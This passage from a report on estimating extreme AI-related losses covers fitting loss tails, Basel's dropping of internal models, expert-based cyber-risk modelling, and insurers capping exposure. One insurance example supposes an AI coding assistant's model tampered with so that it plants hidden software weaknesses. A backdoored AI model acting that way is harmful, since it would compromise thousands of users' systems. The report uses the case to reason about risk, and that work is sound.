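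Many US banks fitted distributions to their own losses and used those distributions to estimate their total losses in a very bad year. Guidance from the Federal Reserve allowed a bank with little internal data to give more weight to scenarios and to other banks' losses.

The invented AI record shows how unstable such an estimate can be. With a tail this heavy, a single loss makes up most of the total in a very bad year, so the 1,000-year loss is a fair substitute for the 1,000-year total. The fit to all 20 losses gives a 1,000-year loss of about $4 billion. Without the $58 million loss it is about $180 million, and with a $1 billion loss added it is over $400 billion. Banks had more data than this, but *Bank capital for operational risk* reports that small changes in the data still had "dramatic impacts" on the results of their models.

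In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abandon the approach. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) gave two main reasons: the approach was inherently complex, and banks modelled their losses so differently that nobody could compare the results. This had made capital calculations more variable and eroded confidence in them. In December 2017 the committee confirmed that a revised standardised approach would replace the internal models (Bank for International Settlements, 2017).

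The new formula, as BIS sets it out, starts from a measure of the bank's business taken from its accounts, then adjusts for the bank's average past losses, without fitting a tail. Large losses also affect an average, but much less than they affect a 1,000-year estimate. Removing the $58 million loss from the invented list halves the average yearly loss but divides the estimated 1,000-year loss by more than 20.

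Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the March 2016 version of the formula under hypothetical and realistic conditions. They found that it responded poorly when a bank's risks changed. They also found that its results generally varied more between banks than those of fitted models, which was the problem regulators wanted to fix. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that banks would reuse fitted models for Pillar 2, the part of the rules under which supervisors review each bank's particular risks.

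The committee stopped letting each bank's own fit determine its minimum capital, but it never claimed that fitting a tail was useless. If AI companies used their own fits to show compliance with a safety limit, their results would be hard to compare, as the banks' were. The companies would also have far fewer losses to fit and no agreed definition of an AI loss. Under a compromise from *Bank capital for operational risk*, the regulator would fix the key parameters and each company would scale the result to its own data. If every company used the same α, differences between their figures would reflect their rates and typical losses. The figures would then be comparable, but they could all be wrong if the regulator chose the wrong α.

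### Adding information about causes

Aviation regulators set limits on failure rates that are far too strict for any loss record to verify. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers support such figures by working out how parts can fail and what each failure would cause.

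Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt this kind of reasoning to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They choose a set of scenarios, break each into steps, and estimate the harm without AI. Next they pick indicators, such as scores on tests of hacking skill, and ask experts how a given score would change each part of the model. Finally, they use a computer simulation to combine the estimates and their uncertainty.

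The expected yearly damage from cyberattacks is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Suppose 20 groups each make ten attempts, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million. That gives four successful attacks and $20 million in damage a year. If AI doubled all four factors, the damage would rise 16-fold to $320 million.

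Errors in the four factors also multiply. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of three either way and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. If the experts overestimate every factor threefold, the product is 81 times too high.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of attack and estimated that the AI systems then available increased the risk in seven. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and then revised their figures. The team also used language models as simulated experts to cover all nine kinds. The models' probability estimates were close to the experts', but their estimates of increases in quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were often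 smaller. The models' estimates also showed less uncertainty, especially for more capable AI.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but the numbers are still useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two experts' estimates of total damage differ tenfold, they can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage each one does.

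Unlike a fit to past losses, this method can include a new capability before it has caused any loss. But the tail is still uncertain. The experts give a most likely value and a range for the damage from one attack, and the analyst chooses a distribution that matches them. Two distributions can agree on that range but give very different probabilities to losses a thousand times the most likely value. Analysts can use loss records to check whether the chosen distribution produces about the right number of moderately large losses.

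Both studies start with scenarios that someone has chosen, and Carpenter and colleagues concentrate on finding more. In their "dark speculation", one team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might have limited the damage. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups work separately and repeat the exercise, gradually adding events nobody had imagined. Decision-makers receive a summary of the results. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain both alarm and complacency, because participants have to turn vague fears into specific scenarios and estimate their probability.

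An analyst can add such scenarios to a fitted curve if they describe separate processes. Suppose underwriters consider three catastrophes that would each cost more than $1 billion, and put their yearly rates at 1 in 200, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000. These rates add up to 0.008 a year. Adding the 0.004 a year from the curve fitted to everyday losses gives 0.012, which shortens the return period from 250 years to 83. The total will be too high if one scenario is just a large version of an everyday loss, because the curve already includes it, and too low if the team has missed a scenario.

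The underwriters' numbers are the weak point. Underwriters can check an estimate for house fires against thousands of claims, but nobody has a record of the catastrophes in these scenarios. In the terrorism exercise that Carpenter and his colleagues use as a model, insurers estimate what a specified bomb would cost them, which is easier than estimating how likely the bomb is.

### Limiting a loss without estimating its probability

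In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re argued that the probability of some AI events cannot be estimated, and that insurers should instead limit what they could lose. Its example was a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a premium of $15,000 and a limit of $2 million. Ordinary incidents produce about 200 claims a year, averaging $250,000. The insurer can price these from its own past claims, and they cost $50 million a year, against $150 million in premiums.

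Now suppose 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with its underlying model so that it inserts a hidden weakness into their software. Gen Re says that no insurer's records contain such an event. The insurer can still calculate the most it could have to pay for one:

$$4{,}000\times \$2\text{ million}=\$8\text{ billion}$$

That is 53 times its yearly premiums. If the policies instead cap losses from a shared software source at $100,000 each, the maximum falls to $400 million, or 2.7 times yearly premiums. Ordinary claims bring the total to about three times premiums, which is also where many reinsurance contracts stop paying.

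The calculation depends on knowing which customers share a supplier. Gen Re acknowledges that an event could spread through a connection the insurer has missed. Even then, the cap limits the insurer's loss from one event to $1 billion, because there are only 10,000 policies.

The insurer still has to set a price for the capped cover, and any price implies a probability. A charge of $5 million a year breaks even if the event happens once in 80 years. The cap lets the insurer afford a bad guess. If the true rate were 1 in 20, the insurer would pay an average of $20 million a year with the cap and up to $400 million a year without it.

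Gen Re has a commercial interest in this argument. It shares in other insurers' losses, so stricter limits in their policies reduce what it might have to pay, and its claim that no probability can be estimated supports such limits. Its arithmetic is correct, but past software supply-chain attacks are at least weak evidence about the rate.

The cap also does not reduce the harm. If each of the 4,000 companies lost $2 million, the total would still be $8 billion, and they would bear $7.6 billion of it themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) excludes risk transfer from its list of safety measures for this reason. A contractual limit can keep an insurer solvent, but a government estimating how much damage AI could do must also count the losses outside the contract.

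### What a report of a fit should disclose

Readers need to know which events went into the fit and which the analyst left out. The report should give the source, the dates, the unit of harm and the definition of an AI loss, and explain how the analyst grouped losses with a common cause. If a large loss is disputed, such as a jury award under appeal, the report should give the result with and without it.

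A risk assessment that uses a fitted tail should state the number of exceedances, k, and the return period at every threshold the analyst tried. It should also say how the analyst calculated each interval and whether the interval allows for the choice of threshold.

A risk assessment should include at least one alternative to the GPD, such as a lognormal or a power law with a stated maximum, even if both distributions fit the observed losses equally well. The important comparison is how far their estimates differ at the severity of interest. Assessors should publish their data and code where confidentiality allows, since Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to remove errors. They also suggest appointing a second team to argue that the danger is greater than the first team found.

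Finally, the report should give the largest observed loss, state how many times larger each claimed severity is, and refit the curve without that loss. A pure power law with α = 1 gives these results for the 20 invented losses, the largest of which is $58 million. The last row uses the low reading of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

| Severity | Multiple of the largest loss | Return period | 95% range |
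|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.17 | 2.5 years | 0.9 to 7 years |
| $100 million | 1.7 | 25 years | 3 to 190 years |
| $1 billion | 17 | 250 years | 12 to 5,200 years |
| $200 billion | 3,400 | 50,000 years | 240 to 10 million years |

The ranges cover only the random error in α, not the uncertainty about which curve to use, so for the last row the analyst should either give the other curves' estimates next to the 50,000 years or leave the figure out.
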